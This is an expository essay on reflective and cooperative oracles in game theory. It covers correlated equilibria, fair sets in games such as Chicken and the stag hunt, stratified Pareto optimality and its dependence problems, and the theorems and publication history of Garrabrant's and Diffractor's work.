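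The participants concluded that they needed to ask the oracle a different kind of question, but ran out of time before working out which. One of them, Jessica Taylor, also a co-author of *Reflective Oracles*, found a construction that works in 2017. It has four parts:

1. There is a finite set of programs, all of which provably halt. An oracle assigns one definite answer to each program, and a random draw from a distribution D determines which oracle the programs get.
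2. Each program outputs a query, which lists several quantities that depend on the oracle and asks which of them has the highest expected value.
3. A program's query may not depend on the oracle's answer to that same program. This rules out programs like the liar.
4. D is reflective if every answer that has a positive probability is correct under the distribution we get by conditioning D on the oracle having given that answer.

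The last part adds what the workshop's definition lacked. To represent a game, we give each player a program that queries the oracle for the action with the highest expected utility when the other players' actions are the oracle's answers to their programs. Each answer instructs the player to take an action, which must be the best one given what the player can infer about the others from that answer. This is the condition for a correlated equilibrium, so the reflective oracle distributions for these programs correspond to the game's correlated equilibria.

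To prove that a reflective distribution exists, Taylor looks for one in which the answers are independent. Kakutani's theorem guarantees independent random answers that are all correct under the overall distribution. Conditioning on one answer doesn't change the distribution of the others, and a query can't depend on its own answer, so each answer is still correct after conditioning. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium for the same reason.

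The workshop report also considers a more radical change, in which players treat their own actions as evidence about the others' actions. Suppose both players almost always cooperate, but occasionally both defect. Each player can then expect the other to match its action, so cooperation looks better. In Taylor's construction, by contrast, a player told to cooperate compares both actions using the same beliefs about the other player, and so prefers to defect. The evidential approach would make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but its definition was far too permissive. A commenter pointed out that an outcome qualifies if, for every alternative action a player could take, some response by the other would leave that player no better off. The reply conceded that the definition was probably wrong and proposed another, which also seemed to fail.

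### Why convexity is useful

Ordinary reflective oracles do not form a convex set, so averaging the probabilities of two reflective oracles can produce an oracle that isn't reflective. For example, a program that asks the oracle about its own output and returns the answer can return 1 with probability 0, 0.5 or 1. It can't return 1 with probability 0.3, because the oracle would then have to answer 0 with certainty.

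Reflective oracle distributions avoid this problem. Suppose D₀ and D₁ are both reflective, and we use a biased coin to choose between them. If only one of them ever gives a particular answer, the distribution conditional on that answer is unchanged, so the answer is still correct. If both sometimes give it, the distribution conditional on the answer is a mixture of the two original conditional distributions. The answer is correct under both, meaning that it has the highest expected value, and this also holds under any mixture of them. The combined distribution is therefore reflective.

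Taylor's construction doesn't allow the program that asks about itself, but two programs that each try to match the other behave similarly. They can both return 0, both return 1, or follow a shared random draw that makes both return 1 with probability 0.3.

Taylor also proved that the set of reflective distributions is a Kakutani map of the numerical parameters in the queries, such as the payoffs of a game. The set is nonempty and convex for each value of the parameters, so she only has to show that the graph is closed. This means that when a sequence of parameters and a sequence of reflective distributions for them both converge, the limiting distribution is reflective for the limiting parameters. Any answer with positive probability in the limiting distribution also has positive probability in every distribution from some point on, so it is correct in each of those. An answer is correct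 when its expected value is at least as high as that of every alternative, and these inequalities still hold in the limit.

The stag hunt shows the benefit of this. Suppose a hare is worth h instead of 3, and a stag is still worth 4 to each hunter. If h is below 0, the only equilibrium is for both to hunt the stag, and if h is above 4, the only one is for both to hunt hares. In between, both of these are equilibria, and so is each hunter choosing the stag with probability h/4. As h rises from below 0 to above 4, any choice of Nash equilibrium has to jump at some point. The mixed equilibrium doesn't give a gradual path from stag to hares, because it starts at hares when h is 0 and only reaches the stag when h is 4.

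With correlated equilibria, the players can use a shared random draw to both hunt the stag with probability 1 − h/4 and both hunt hares otherwise. As h increases, their play shifts smoothly from always hunting the stag to always hunting hares. A Kakutani map doesn't always contain a continuous choice like this one, but it is close enough to continuous that players might be able to reason about how changing their policies would affect the equilibrium.

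Correlated equilibria are also much easier to compute than Nash equilibria, as Huang, Kline and Man (2025) note in *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium*. Taylor conjectured that reflective oracle distributions have a similar advantage, in that an algorithm could find approximate ones for a finite set of queries in polynomial time.

### Fair sets and correlation in Chicken

To compare the approaches, consider a version of Chicken in which a driver who swerves always gets 2. A driver who goes straight gets 3 if the other swerves and 0 if they crash. Let a be the probability that player 1 goes straight and b the probability that player 2 does. Going straight gives player 1 an average of 3(1 − b), which is 1 − 3b more than it gets by swerving, so

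U1 = 2 + a(1 − 3b) and U2 = 2 + b(1 − 3a).

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In the third, each goes straight with probability 1/3 and gets an expected payoff of 2, the same as from always swerving. If both players use best replies as their fair sets, the Pareto step eliminates the third equilibrium, because (3, 2) is better for player 1 and no worse for player 2. The step doesn't determine whether the outcome is (3, 2) or (2, 3).

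Suppose instead that each player considers itself exploited if the other gets more than it does, as in Garrabrant's first example. Since U1 − U2 = a − b, player 1 requires a ≥ b and player 2 requires b ≥ a. Both fair sets are valid, because a player can always satisfy its condition by going straight. The sets overlap where a = b, and each player then gets 2 + a − 3a². This payoff is highest at a = 1/6, where both get 25/12, or about 2.08. The outcome isn't a Nash equilibrium, because either player could get 2.5 by always going straight if the other still did so with probability 1/6.

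No independent mixing can give both players more than this. Their gains over 2 are a(1 − 3b) and b(1 − 3a), and the product of these gains is

a(1 − 3a) × b(1 − 3b).

If both players gain, a and b are both between 0 and 1/3, and each factor is at most 1/12. The product is therefore at most 1/144, so the two gains can't both exceed 1/12.

With a shared fair coin, player 1 can go straight and player 2 swerve on heads, and they can swap roles on tails. Each gets 2.5 on average. This is a correlated equilibrium because a player who knows the other will swerve gets 3 by going straight and 2 by swerving, while a player who knows the other will go straight gets 2 by swerving and 0 by going straight. It is also the best equal outcome, since the two payoffs never add up to more than 5.

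| What the players do | Player 1 | Player 2 | Type of equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 goes straight, player 2 swerves | 3 | 2 | Nash |
| Each goes straight with probability 1/3 | 2 | 2 | Nash |
| Each refuses to get less than the other | 2.08 | 2.08 | None |
| A shared coin decides who goes straight | 2.5 | 2.5 | Correlated |

If both players distrust unequal outcomes and have no coin to flip, each gains only 1/12 over the payoff from swerving, compared with 1/2 when they can use a coin to take turns at random.

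The fair set does well against a best responder, which swerves if player 1's probability a of going straight is above 1/3 and goes straight if a is below 1/3. In every outcome that both accept, the best responder gets 2, and the only Pareto optimum is (3, 2), where player 1 always goes straight. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same idea of fairness led to mutual defection. In chicken, the fair set does badly if player 2 always goes straight, because it then requires player 1 to go straight too, and they crash.

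In Aumann's version of Chicken, the ranking is reversed. A player that refuses to get less than the other must again go straight at least as often as the other, and two such players do best by both swerving, which gives them 6 each. No correlated equilibrium gives both players more than 5.25. They get 5.25 each if a mediator tells both to swerve half the time and chooses each of the two unequal outcomes a quarter of the time. A player told to swerve is then indifferent between obeying and going straight, and would go straight if mutual swerving were any more likely. So each approach can reach outcomes that the other can't, because fair sets let players give up a gain they could get by deviating, while correlated equilibria let them coordinate their randomness.

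### Adding shared randomness to fair sets

Fair sets do not reach 2.5 each in the first version of Chicken because Garrabrant defines an outcome as a list of independent strategies. A simple fix is to make the coin part of the game. Each player's strategy then has one probability of going straight on heads and another on tails. These strategies still form a compact, convex region, so the existence theorem applies without change. If both players still refuse to get less than the other on average, they must go straight equally often overall. In the best outcomes they both accept, one player goes straight on heads and the other on tails, which gives them 2.5 each.

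This remedy assumes that the players already have a suitable coin. In Aumann's example, the drivers need a mediator who draws one of three equally likely recommendations and gives them private information about the draw. With a reflective oracle distribution, the oracle itself could supply whatever correlation the players need. No published work seems to combine such distributions with fair sets.

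One obstacle is the existence proof. In Garrabrant's version, each player's map gives strategies for that player alone, and any combination of these strategies is an outcome. A joint distribution also specifies how the players' actions are correlated, and no single player controls that correlation. The condition for a valid fair set would therefore have to change.

The Pareto step would also remove the convexity that makes oracle distributions attractive. In Aumann's Chicken, (7, 2) and (2, 7) are both Pareto optimal among the correlated equilibria, but an equal mixture of them gives each player 4.5, less than the 5.25 each gets in another correlated equilibrium. Huang and colleagues also lose convexity when they keep only the correlated equilibria that survive rare mistakes by the mediator. The remaining equilibria form a finite number of convex pieces, and a mixture of equilibria from different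 pieces may not survive such mistakes.

The closest existing work is *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), which studies programs that simulate each other and extends the version of NicerBot that works without an oracle. The programs read a shared sequence of random numbers and count how many come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, a program acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates all the programs on shortened copies of the sequence, as if at earlier rounds of a repeated game, and responds to what they did. The programs can therefore punish one another for behaviour in the simulated earlier rounds, even though they play the real game only once.

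Cooper and colleagues prove that these programs can achieve, in equilibrium, any payoffs that the players could reach with correlated actions, provided that each player gets more than it could guarantee itself against hostile opponents acting independently. In the first version of Chicken, that guarantee is 2, so the programs can achieve 2.5 each. But they can also achieve 2.1 for one player and 2.9 for the other, and the theorem doesn't determine what happens if the players submit programs for different splits.

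Shared randomness can matter even if the outcome itself involves no randomness. In one game, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if all cooperate. A lone defector gets 14 and the others get nothing, unless both of the others hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. Without a shared random sequence, a pirate can defect with probability 3/4 so that each of the others notices only 3/4 of the time, independently of the other. If each hires a lawyer whenever they notice, both do so with probability 9/16, and the defector gets 9. Otherwise the defector gets 13 on average, for an overall average of 10.75. Other punishments also leave the defector with more than 10, so the programs can't sustain full cooperation. A shared sequence makes full cooperation sustainable by letting the two honest pirates coordinate their punishment.

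## Whose preferences count: stratified Pareto optimality

The examples so far have applied the Pareto step only to the players' preferences. But someone outside the game may also care how it ends, and counting that person's preferences can undo the cooperation the procedure was meant to achieve.

### The jailer

*Cooperative Oracles* returns to the prisoner's dilemma in which each player refuses to get less than the other. The outcomes they both accept are those with p = q = x, where each gets x, and the procedure selects x = 1.

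Now add a jailer, who has no choices to make and wants the prisoners to do badly. His utility is

U3 = −U1 − U2.

The jailer has only one possible response to what the prisoners do, so his fair set must contain every outcome. The outcomes acceptable to all three are therefore still those with p = q, and he gets −2x in each of them.

The three utilities always add up to 0, so nobody can gain unless someone else loses, and every outcome is Pareto optimal. Even mutual defection qualifies, because moving to full cooperation would lower the jailer's utility from 0 to −2. The procedure can now choose any x from 0 to 1, the same ambiguity that two matchers face with an ordinary reflective oracle.

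We can't solve this by ignoring players who have no choices. If the jailer could choose which hat to wear, this rule would no longer exclude him, but the prisoners would have no more reason to care about him. The problem also extends far beyond one spiteful onlooker. The introduction to *Cooperative Oracles* treats every program as having a utility function, which might be written in a comment in its source code. For each of these programs, there is another with the opposite utility function. If all their preferences count, everything is Pareto optimal, so the Pareto step rules nothing out.

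### Dependence between players

Garrabrant solves this by ignoring the jailer, because the prisoners don't depend on him. Each player i specifies a set Dᵢ of players it depends on. The actions of these players must be enough to determine Uᵢ, and changing anyone else's action must never move an outcome into or out of player i's fair set. In the example, each prisoner's set contains the two prisoners, and the jailer's set contains all three players.

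Dependence is also transitive, so if Alice depends on Bob and Bob depends on Carol, then Alice depends on Carol, even if Carol's actions don't directly affect Alice's utility. Every player also counts as depending on itself.

Let r and r′ be two outcomes that everyone accepts. Then r′ is a stratified Pareto improvement over r for player i if it meets three conditions:

1. Player i gets more utility in r′ than in r.
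2. Every player that i depends on gets at least as much in r′ as in r.
3. Every player that doesn't depend on i uses the same strategy in both outcomes.

An outcome is stratified Pareto optimal for player i if player i has no such improvement available. It is a stratified Pareto optimum if this is true for every player.

Under the third condition, the utility of any player j who doesn't depend on i stays the same. None of the players that j depends on can depend on i, since j would then depend on i through them. All of these players therefore keep their strategies, which leaves j's utility unchanged. The second condition then matters only for players that i depends on and that also depend on i.

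| Player j's relation to player i | Can j's strategy change? | Can j's utility fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Each depends on the other | Yes | No |
| j doesn't depend on i | No | No, it stays the same |
| j depends on i, but i doesn't depend on j | Yes | Yes |

The jailer is in the last row relative to each prisoner. If x is below 1, raising it to 1 is a stratified Pareto improvement for player 1. Both prisoners gain, and the jailer's loss doesn't count because player 1 doesn't depend on him. At x = 1, neither prisoner can do better in an outcome that both accept. The jailer can't improve on it either, because the prisoners don't depend on him, so the third condition holds their strategies fixed. Full cooperation is again the only outcome the procedure can choose.

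The direction of dependence is easy to get wrong, and it appears to be reversed between published versions of the definition. If we swapped "depends on i" and "i depends on" throughout, the jailer's preferences would take priority. He could improve any outcome with x above 0 by lowering x, and the prisoners could never raise x against his preferences, so the only optimum would be mutual defection.

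### Comparison with ordinary Pareto improvements

One reader objected that the definition of a stratified Pareto improvement is stricter than the ordinary one. It needs to be looser, so that more changes count as improvements and outcomes such as mutual defection are excluded. The second condition requires that some players not lose, and the third implies that the others get exactly what they had before. The reader concluded that nobody can lose, so every stratified Pareto improvement is also an ordinary one.

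This argument is wrong only because the two conditions don't cover players in the last row of the table. Moving the prisoners from defection to cooperation is a stratified Pareto improvement but not an ordinary one, because the jailer loses 2. The reader later withdrew the argument.

The objection is partly right, though, because some ordinary Pareto improvements are not stratified ones. Suppose a busker doesn't care whether she plays a waltz or a tango, and her only listener prefers the tango. The listener depends on the busker, but not vice versa. Switching from the waltz to the tango would make the listener better off without making the busker worse off. But it isn't a stratified Pareto improvement for the busker, who gains nothing, or for the listener, because the third condition holds the busker's choice fixed. Both tunes are therefore stratified Pareto optimal, so an onlooker's preferences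 don't count even as a tie-breaker.

Dropping the third condition, as the reader suggested, would give the listener the tango, but there would be no optimum if a second listener preferred the waltz. Whenever the busker might play the waltz, making the tango more likely would count as an improvement because it would benefit the first listener. Whenever she might play the tango, the same would be true of the waltz and the second listener. Neither listener depends on the other, so the second condition wouldn't prevent either change. Without the third condition, a change that helped two players in a stag hunt could also count as an improvement even if it made two drivers in an unrelated game of Chicken worse off.

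### Why an optimum exists with finitely many players

With finitely many players, we can find a stratified Pareto optimum by settling one group at a time:

1. Put players in the same group if they depend on each other. Since there are finitely many groups, at least one of them doesn't depend on anyone outside it.
2. The utilities and fair sets of the players in this group involve only the group itself, so we can treat it as a separate game. By the earlier existence theorem, this game has an outcome that all its players accept and that is Pareto optimal for them.
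3. Fix these players' strategies and treat them as constants. Among the remaining players, some group now depends on nobody whose strategy is still open. Choose a Pareto optimum for that group, and continue until every strategy is fixed.

Suppose the result were not stratified Pareto optimal, so that some player i had a stratified Pareto improvement. If i depends on a player outside its group, that player doesn't depend on i, since otherwise it would be in the group. The third condition therefore keeps that player's strategy fixed. Nobody in i's group can lose, and i gains. So the group could have made an ordinary Pareto improvement when we chose its strategies, which contradicts how we chose them.

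In the example, the prisoners form the first group and settle on full cooperation. The jailer forms the second group, has nothing left to decide, and gets −2.

### An infinite chain

The proof starts from a group that depends on nobody else, but with infinitely many players there may be no such group. Garrabrant's example has a player for every integer, including the negative ones. Player i outputs 1 with probability rᵢ, which is also its utility. It accepts an outcome if rᵢ is half of rᵢ₋₁ or if rᵢ₋₁ is 0.

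These are valid fair sets. The map assigns to each outcome the single value rᵢ₋₁/2 if rᵢ₋₁ is above 0, and the whole interval from 0 to 1 otherwise. Its graph is closed because rᵢ₋₁/2 approaches 0 as rᵢ₋₁ does, and 0 is in the interval. (One reader noticed that Garrabrant's own formula, which leaves rᵢ unchanged when rᵢ₋₁ is 0, doesn't have a closed graph. It describes the same fair set, so the example still works.)

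In one outcome that everyone accepts, all the probabilities are 0. In any other, some player has a positive probability. Its predecessor's probability is either twice as large or 0. The doubling can't continue indefinitely, because probabilities can't exceed 1, so there must be a first player with a positive probability. Everyone before that player has probability 0, and everyone after it has half the probability of the player before. The table shows three of these outcomes:

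| First positive player | r₋₂ | r₋₁ | r₀ | r₁ | r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Player −1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Player −2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

Each player depends on all earlier players, through their fair sets, and on no later ones. Moving from the first row to the second is therefore a stratified Pareto improvement for player −1, because its utility rises from 0 to 1, earlier players stay at 0, and later players' losses don't count. Player −2 can improve on the second row in the same way, player −3 on the third, and so on. Any player can also improve on the outcome in which everyone has 0. So no outcome is stratified Pareto optimal for everyone.

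If the chain had a first player, that player would choose 1, the next would have to choose 1/2, and so on, and the result would be a stratified Pareto optimum. Garrabrant notes that such optima exist whenever dependence can't be traced back through an endless series of groups.

### Almost stratified Pareto optima

For the remaining cases, Garrabrant weakens the definition by including limits. An outcome is almost stratified Pareto optimal for player i if it is a limit of outcomes that are stratified Pareto optimal for player i. It is an almost stratified Pareto optimum if this is true for every player.

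In the chain, the outcome in which everyone has 0 meets this definition. If player −20 is the first player with a positive probability, and that probability is 1, then player 0 has a probability of about one in a million. Player 0 can't improve on this, because its predecessor's probability is positive and the only value player 0 accepts is half that probability. This outcome is therefore stratified Pareto optimal for player 0. As we choose an earlier and earlier first player, every player's probability approaches 0. The same argument works for every player in the chain.

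This is also the only almost stratified Pareto optimum. In any other outcome that everyone accepts, the first player with positive probability comes right after a player with probability 0. But in every outcome that is stratified Pareto optimal for the earlier player, its probability is positive and twice its successor's. Limits of these outcomes keep that ratio, so they can't give the earlier player probability 0 and its successor a positive probability.

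The weakened definition therefore selects the worst acceptable outcome, since every other one gives some players more and nobody less. Garrabrant admits that the definition may seem unnatural at first, but he considers it the most we could hope for. Since players have only roughly continuous access to what the others do, he thinks an outcome should fail the test only if someone can point to an improvement in a continuous way. Player 0 can choose 1 if its predecessor's probability is exactly 0, but if that probability is one in a billion, player 0 has to choose half that. An improvement that disappears after such a small change isn't much use to players who can't reliably tell the two cases apart.

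The existence proof uses the fact that, in a compact space, if every finite selection from a collection of closed sets has a point in common, then the whole collection does too. We first apply this to the fair sets. By Kakutani's theorem, any finite group of players has an outcome they all accept, so by compactness there is an outcome that all the players accept.

For any finite number of players, we can find one of these outcomes that is stratified Pareto optimal for all of them by maximising their utilities group by group, starting with those that don't depend on the others. This outcome is also almost stratified Pareto optimal for all of them. The outcomes that are almost stratified Pareto optimal for a given player form a closed set, because we included the limits. So some outcome is almost stratified Pareto optimal for everyone.

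The chain shows why the limits are necessary. For players −3 to 3, the outcome in which player −10 is the first positive player is stratified Pareto optimal. Any other finite set of players also has an outcome that is stratified Pareto optimal for all of them, but the whole chain has none.

### A jailer with a tiny influence

The main objection to the definition came from a reader who gave the jailer a trivial power. He must grant an extra 10⁻¹⁰ of utility to one of the prisoners, and he decides which. If he chooses player 1 with probability s, the utilities are

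U1 = 2q − p + 10⁻¹⁰s

U2 = 2p − q + 10⁻¹⁰(1 − s)

U3 = −U1 − U2.

Now all three players depend on one another, so a stratified Pareto improvement can't make any of them worse off. Their utilities still add up to 0, so every outcome with p = q is optimal again, including mutual defection. The jailer's gift is only a ten-billionth of what each prisoner gains from full cooperation, but it makes his preferences count as much as theirs.

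Even if the jailer could affect only player 1 directly, player 2 would still depend on him through player 1. In a world where almost everyone has a slight effect on someone else, such chains of dependence could join everyone into a single group. A stratified Pareto optimum would then be an ordinary Pareto optimum, and the original problem would return.

Garrabrant agreed with the objection. He called better notions of dependence the most interesting direction for future work, and said he and his colleagues had not worked out how to deal with the problem. He had planned a fifth post on alternatives but stopped working on the series when a coauthor began turning it into a paper.

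The definition can also fail when the jailer has no influence. Player 1 can list the jailer in D₁ unnecessarily, and both prisoners then depend on him. A similar problem can arise with programs. In the introduction to *Cooperative Oracles*, one program depends on another if it queries the oracle about the other's output, so a program that ignores the answer still counts as dependent. Garrabrant calls this notion "clunky" and suggests looking instead at the functions that programs compute, though he expects a good definition to be hard to find.

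Another reader of *Cooperative Oracles* suggested measuring dependence by the largest "swing" that one player can cause in another's utility. In the example, the jailer can change player 1's utility by at most 10⁻¹⁰, while player 2 can change it by 2. Comparing swings within one player's utility function avoids the problem of scale, but we would still need a rule for when a swing is small enough to ignore. The measure also misses influence through fair sets. In the infinite chain, each player's utility is its own probability, so no other player can cause a swing in it. But each player's predecessor can determine which probability that player accepts.

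Game theorists use another notion of dependence to break large games into smaller ones. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, study diagrams that show what each player knows when it makes a decision and what affects its utility. They use Daphne Koller and Brian Milch's definition, in which one decision is "strategically relevant" to another if changing the first can make an optimal choice at the second suboptimal. Using strategic relevance to split up a game can make its Nash equilibria exponentially faster to find.

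By this standard, the jailer is irrelevant to the prisoners, because his gift never changes which action is best for either of them. But the prisoners are also irrelevant to each other, because each does best by defecting whatever the other does. Treating them as separate groups would ignore their large effects on each other's utility, which are what make cooperation worthwhile. Strategic relevance is useful for finding Nash equilibria, but Garrabrant needs a notion that excludes the jailer's gift and still includes what the prisoners can do for each other.

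### Stability against coalitions

A third reader suggested dropping dependence and asking instead whether any group of players could do better by itself. An outcome would be stable if no coalition could make all its members better off whatever everyone else did. This is a version of the core, a standard idea in the theory of cooperative games. Song and Guo (2022), in *On Existence of α-Core Solutions for Games with Finite or Infinite Players*, trace this version, the α-core, to work by Robert Aumann in 1961. A coalition S blocks an outcome x if its members have a joint strategy y such that

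uᵢ(y, z) > uᵢ(x)

for every member i and every strategy z of the players outside S. The α-core contains the outcomes that no coalition blocks.

This works well against the jailer. If both prisoners cooperate fully, they are guaranteed at least 1 each, whatever he does. They therefore block every outcome p = q = x with x below 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. The jailer's gift can shift the result by at most its own size, as we would want from a player with so little influence.

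Coalitions are harder to combine with fair sets. In the earlier example where each prisoner claims 1.1 and would give the other only 0.8, the procedure gives both 23/30. If coalitions could use any strategy, the prisoners would block this outcome by cooperating fully and getting 1 each. But neither accepts full cooperation, because the other would get more than 0.8, so we would have to restrict coalitions to acceptable outcomes. Whether an outcome is acceptable can depend on what players outside the coalition do, so it is unclear what the coalition could guarantee its members.

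There may also be no stable outcome. Herbert Scarf proved in 1971 that the α-core is nonempty if there are finitely many players and their utilities are continuous and quasi-concave. Quasi-concavity means that a point between two outcomes is never worse for a player than both. Song and Guo extend the result to some games with infinitely many players, but note that the α-core can be empty in others.

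Without quasi-concavity, it can be empty even with three players. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are dividing $30. Each proposes a division in whole dollars, and if at least two propose the same one, it takes effect. Otherwise nobody gets anything. If they agree on $10 each, Alice and Bob can do better by proposing $15 each for themselves. Carol and Bob can then do better by proposing $16 for Bob and $14 for Carol. Whatever the outcome, some pair gets no more than $20 between them on average, and these two can propose a division of the full $30 that gives both of them more. Stratified Pareto optima exist in this game if everyone accepts every outcome, but they include every division of the full $30, including the one that gives Alice everything.

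## Cooperative oracles: what has been proved and what has not

Stratified Pareto optima identify good outcomes in one game at a time, but programs that use a reflective oracle all share the same oracle, so a cooperative oracle has to determine the outcomes of all games at once. Garrabrant describes the optimality condition as only selecting among fixed points. The programs still follow their source code, and the oracle still has to report their behaviour accurately.

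The exact definitions and theorems come from a 2018 continuation of Garrabrant's series by a researcher who writes as Diffractor.

### From one game to all programs

Diffractor defines a player as a strategy program, which outputs an action, and a utility program, which outputs 0 or 1. The player's utility is the probability that the utility program outputs 1. In the p-and-q game, for example, player 1's utility program can use the oracle with probability 2/3 to sample player 2's action, returning 1 if player 2 cooperates. With the remaining probability 1/3, it samples player 1's action and returns 1 if player 1 defects. Player 1's utility is then (2q + 1 − p)/3, which is the usual 2q − p rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

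Player i depends on player j if either of i's programs may query the oracle about j, or if a chain of such queries leads from i to j. With this notion of dependence, the definition of a stratified Pareto improvement carries over from outcomes to oracles, except that players who don't depend on i need only keep the same utility, not the same strategy.

Switching the indifferent busker from the waltz to the tango doesn't change her utility, so the switch now counts as an improvement for her listener. A second listener who prefers the waltz would block the switch, since that listener would be worse off and doesn't depend on the first. A listener's preferences can therefore break a tie, but only if no other listener objects.

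One reader pointed out that a program can hide a dependence by running another player's code instead of querying the oracle about that player. Diffractor agreed that this works for a single call. But if three players all query one another, the copied code contains further calls, including calls about the player doing the copying, and replacing those with code leads to an infinite regress. The reader also noticed that a player can do the opposite and bring any utility function into the optimisation by querying the oracle about a player who has that utility function and does nothing. For example, a prisoner could bring in the jailer's utility function this way.

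### Weak and strong cooperative oracles

A weak cooperative oracle is a reflective oracle that is almost stratified Pareto optimal for every player. One exists by the weak form of Theorem 1. The proof is the same as the one for outcomes in *Cooperative Oracles*, with outcomes replaced by oracles. An oracle is an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each query. The space of such lists is compact, and the reflective oracles form a nonempty closed subset of it. Maximising utilities group by group therefore still yields an oracle that is stratified Pareto optimal for any finite set of players, and compactness extends the result to all players once limits are included.

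The maximisation requires utilities to vary continuously with the oracle's answers, so a utility program must halt with probability 1 whatever oracle it uses. Such a program will almost certainly finish within some fixed number of steps, and in that time it can make only finitely many different queries to the oracle. Small changes in the answers to those queries can therefore change the utility only slightly.

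Including limits was necessary because of infinite chains of players, but it can also let in bad outcomes in ordinary games. Suppose two matchers both cooperate with probability p, and their utilities are

U1 = p and U2 = the larger of 1 − p and 1/2.

If p is below 1/2, player 1 can gain only if player 2 loses, so the outcome is Pareto optimal. As p approaches 1/2, the utilities approach (1/2, 1/2). A weak cooperative oracle may choose this limit, even though p = 1 would double player 1's utility without lowering player 2's.

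A strong cooperative oracle rules this out. A group of players is well-founded if it is finite and its members query only one another and players in other well-founded groups, so that every chain of dependence ends. A strong cooperative oracle is almost stratified Pareto optimal for all players and fully stratified Pareto optimal for those in well-founded groups. The full version of Theorem 1 is that a strong cooperative oracle exists. The proof first finds oracles that are optimal for all the well-founded groups, then repeats the argument above using only those oracles.

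Diffractor notes that almost all games of interest have finitely many players who depend only on each other, so the stronger guarantee applies to those games. With a strong cooperative oracle, two matchers in the prisoner's dilemma always cooperate. Unlike NicerBot, neither has to risk a small loss to a defector.

Many different oracles meet the definition. In one of Diffractor's examples, one player prefers going to a film and the other prefers staying home with a board game, but both also want to be together. Each player's program picks the activity the other is more likely to pick, with a steep but continuous shift between the two when that probability is near one half. The programs have three fixed points: both pick the film, both pick the board game, or both pick each with probability one half. Every strong cooperative oracle brings the players together, but some lead them to the film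 and others to the board game.

### Which outcomes can an oracle produce?

Theorem 1 compares oracles with other oracles. If some outcome is acceptable to all the players but no reflective oracle would make their programs play it, the theorem ignores it, however good it is. Theorem 2 gives conditions under which this doesn't happen:

- The game has finitely many players, each with finitely many possible outputs.
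- The players query the oracle about each other and nobody else.
- Every player's program halts with probability 1.
- Each player's output probabilities are a continuous function of everyone's output probabilities.

Diffractor defines the "equilibrium set" as the set of outcomes in which every player correctly predicts the others and responds as they predicted. It corresponds to F, the set of outcomes in every player's fair set. Theorem 2 states that under these conditions, every point in the equilibrium set has a reflective oracle that makes the players play it. A corollary states that every Pareto optimal point in the equilibrium set has a strong cooperative oracle that does so.

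For example, take the two players who each claim 1.1 and would grant the other 0.8, with a penalty slope of 0.1 and a refusal to get less than 0. We can write each player as a program that cooperates with probability equal to the smaller of 2q and (23 + 40q)/70, which is continuous in q, the opponent's probability of cooperating. Two such programs have exactly two fixed points: both defect, or both cooperate with probability 23/30. By Theorem 2, each fixed point comes from some reflective oracle, so an ordinary reflective oracle might leave the players with nothing. A strong cooperative oracle gives them 23/30 each, the same compromise that the bargaining procedure in *Cooperative Oracles* produces.

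### Why continuity matters

The continuity condition is awkward because it excludes best responders, which jump from one action to another at a tie. In matching pennies, a best responder is indifferent between heads and tails when its opponent plays heads with probability exactly 1/2. To satisfy Theorem 2, it would have to shift continuously but very quickly, for instance from all tails to all heads as the opponent's probability of heads rises from 0.49 to 0.51.

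This is not a problem for best responders, because Fallenstein and colleagues had already shown that every Nash equilibrium comes from some reflective oracle. But Garrabrant's fair sets allow any Kakutani map, and one might hope that Theorem 2 would too. Diffractor was initially unsure whether continuity was needed.

The obstacle is that a Kakutani map can assign a convex set of responses to one outcome, and it isn't obvious what this means for a program. The more natural interpretation is that the program gives different responses under different oracles, because an oracle may randomise as it likes at an exact tie. Another interpretation is that the program might never halt, which leaves the oracle free to assign it any output probabilities, but a program that never halts doesn't make a move.

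Unfortunately, the responses we get in this way don't always form a convex set. Suppose player A flips a fair coin, and player B asks the oracle whether A returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2. This is an exact tie, so the oracle may answer 1 with any probability x. If the answer is 0, B makes move 3. If the answer is 1, B repeats the query and makes move 1 if the second answer is also 1, and move 2 otherwise. Separate calls are independent, so the probabilities of the three moves are

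x², x(1 − x) and 1 − x.

| x | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Midpoint of the two rows above | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

No oracle produces the midpoint. For move 3 to have probability 0.25, x would have to be 0.75, but then move 1 would have probability 0.5625. If we instead choose x so that move 1 has its midpoint probability, x is about 0.79, and the other two moves have probabilities of about 0.166 and 0.209.

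As x goes from 0 to 1, B's possible responses trace a curve, but a Kakutani map would also have to include the straight line between the curve's ends. If the players liked the midpoint of that line best, the bargaining procedure could select it, but no oracle could make the programs play it. This doesn't affect Theorem 1, which covers only what oracles can produce.

This counterexample shows that we can't replace continuity with Kakutani's conditions, but a weaker requirement than continuity might still be enough. B's responses form a curve because it uses the answer to a tied query twice. A program that makes only one call at a tie, such as a best responder with two actions, mixes two fixed responses in proportions x and 1 − x, so its possible responses form a straight line, which is convex.

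### The publication record

In June 2017, Garrabrant planned five posts, of which three appeared: an introduction, one on bargaining, and one on stratified Pareto optima. The fourth was supposed to define a cooperative oracle and prove that one exists, and the fifth to discuss other notions of dependence. He didn't write either as announced, because a coauthor was preparing a more formal paper.

Several years later, Anthony DiGiovanni, who co-wrote the work on safe Pareto improvements, asked whether this paper had been written, since he couldn't find it. Garrabrant replied that he didn't intend to return to the subject and referred him to Diffractor's post.

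That post partly fills the gap left by the fourth one. It states both theorems and sketches a proof of Theorem 1, but Diffractor left out the full proofs because of their length and offered to post them if anyone was interested. The proof of Theorem 1 is fairly easy to reconstruct from the sketch and Garrabrant's argument for outcomes. The post gives no argument for Theorem 2 or its corollary, so a reader who wants to rely on them has to work out the construction themselves.

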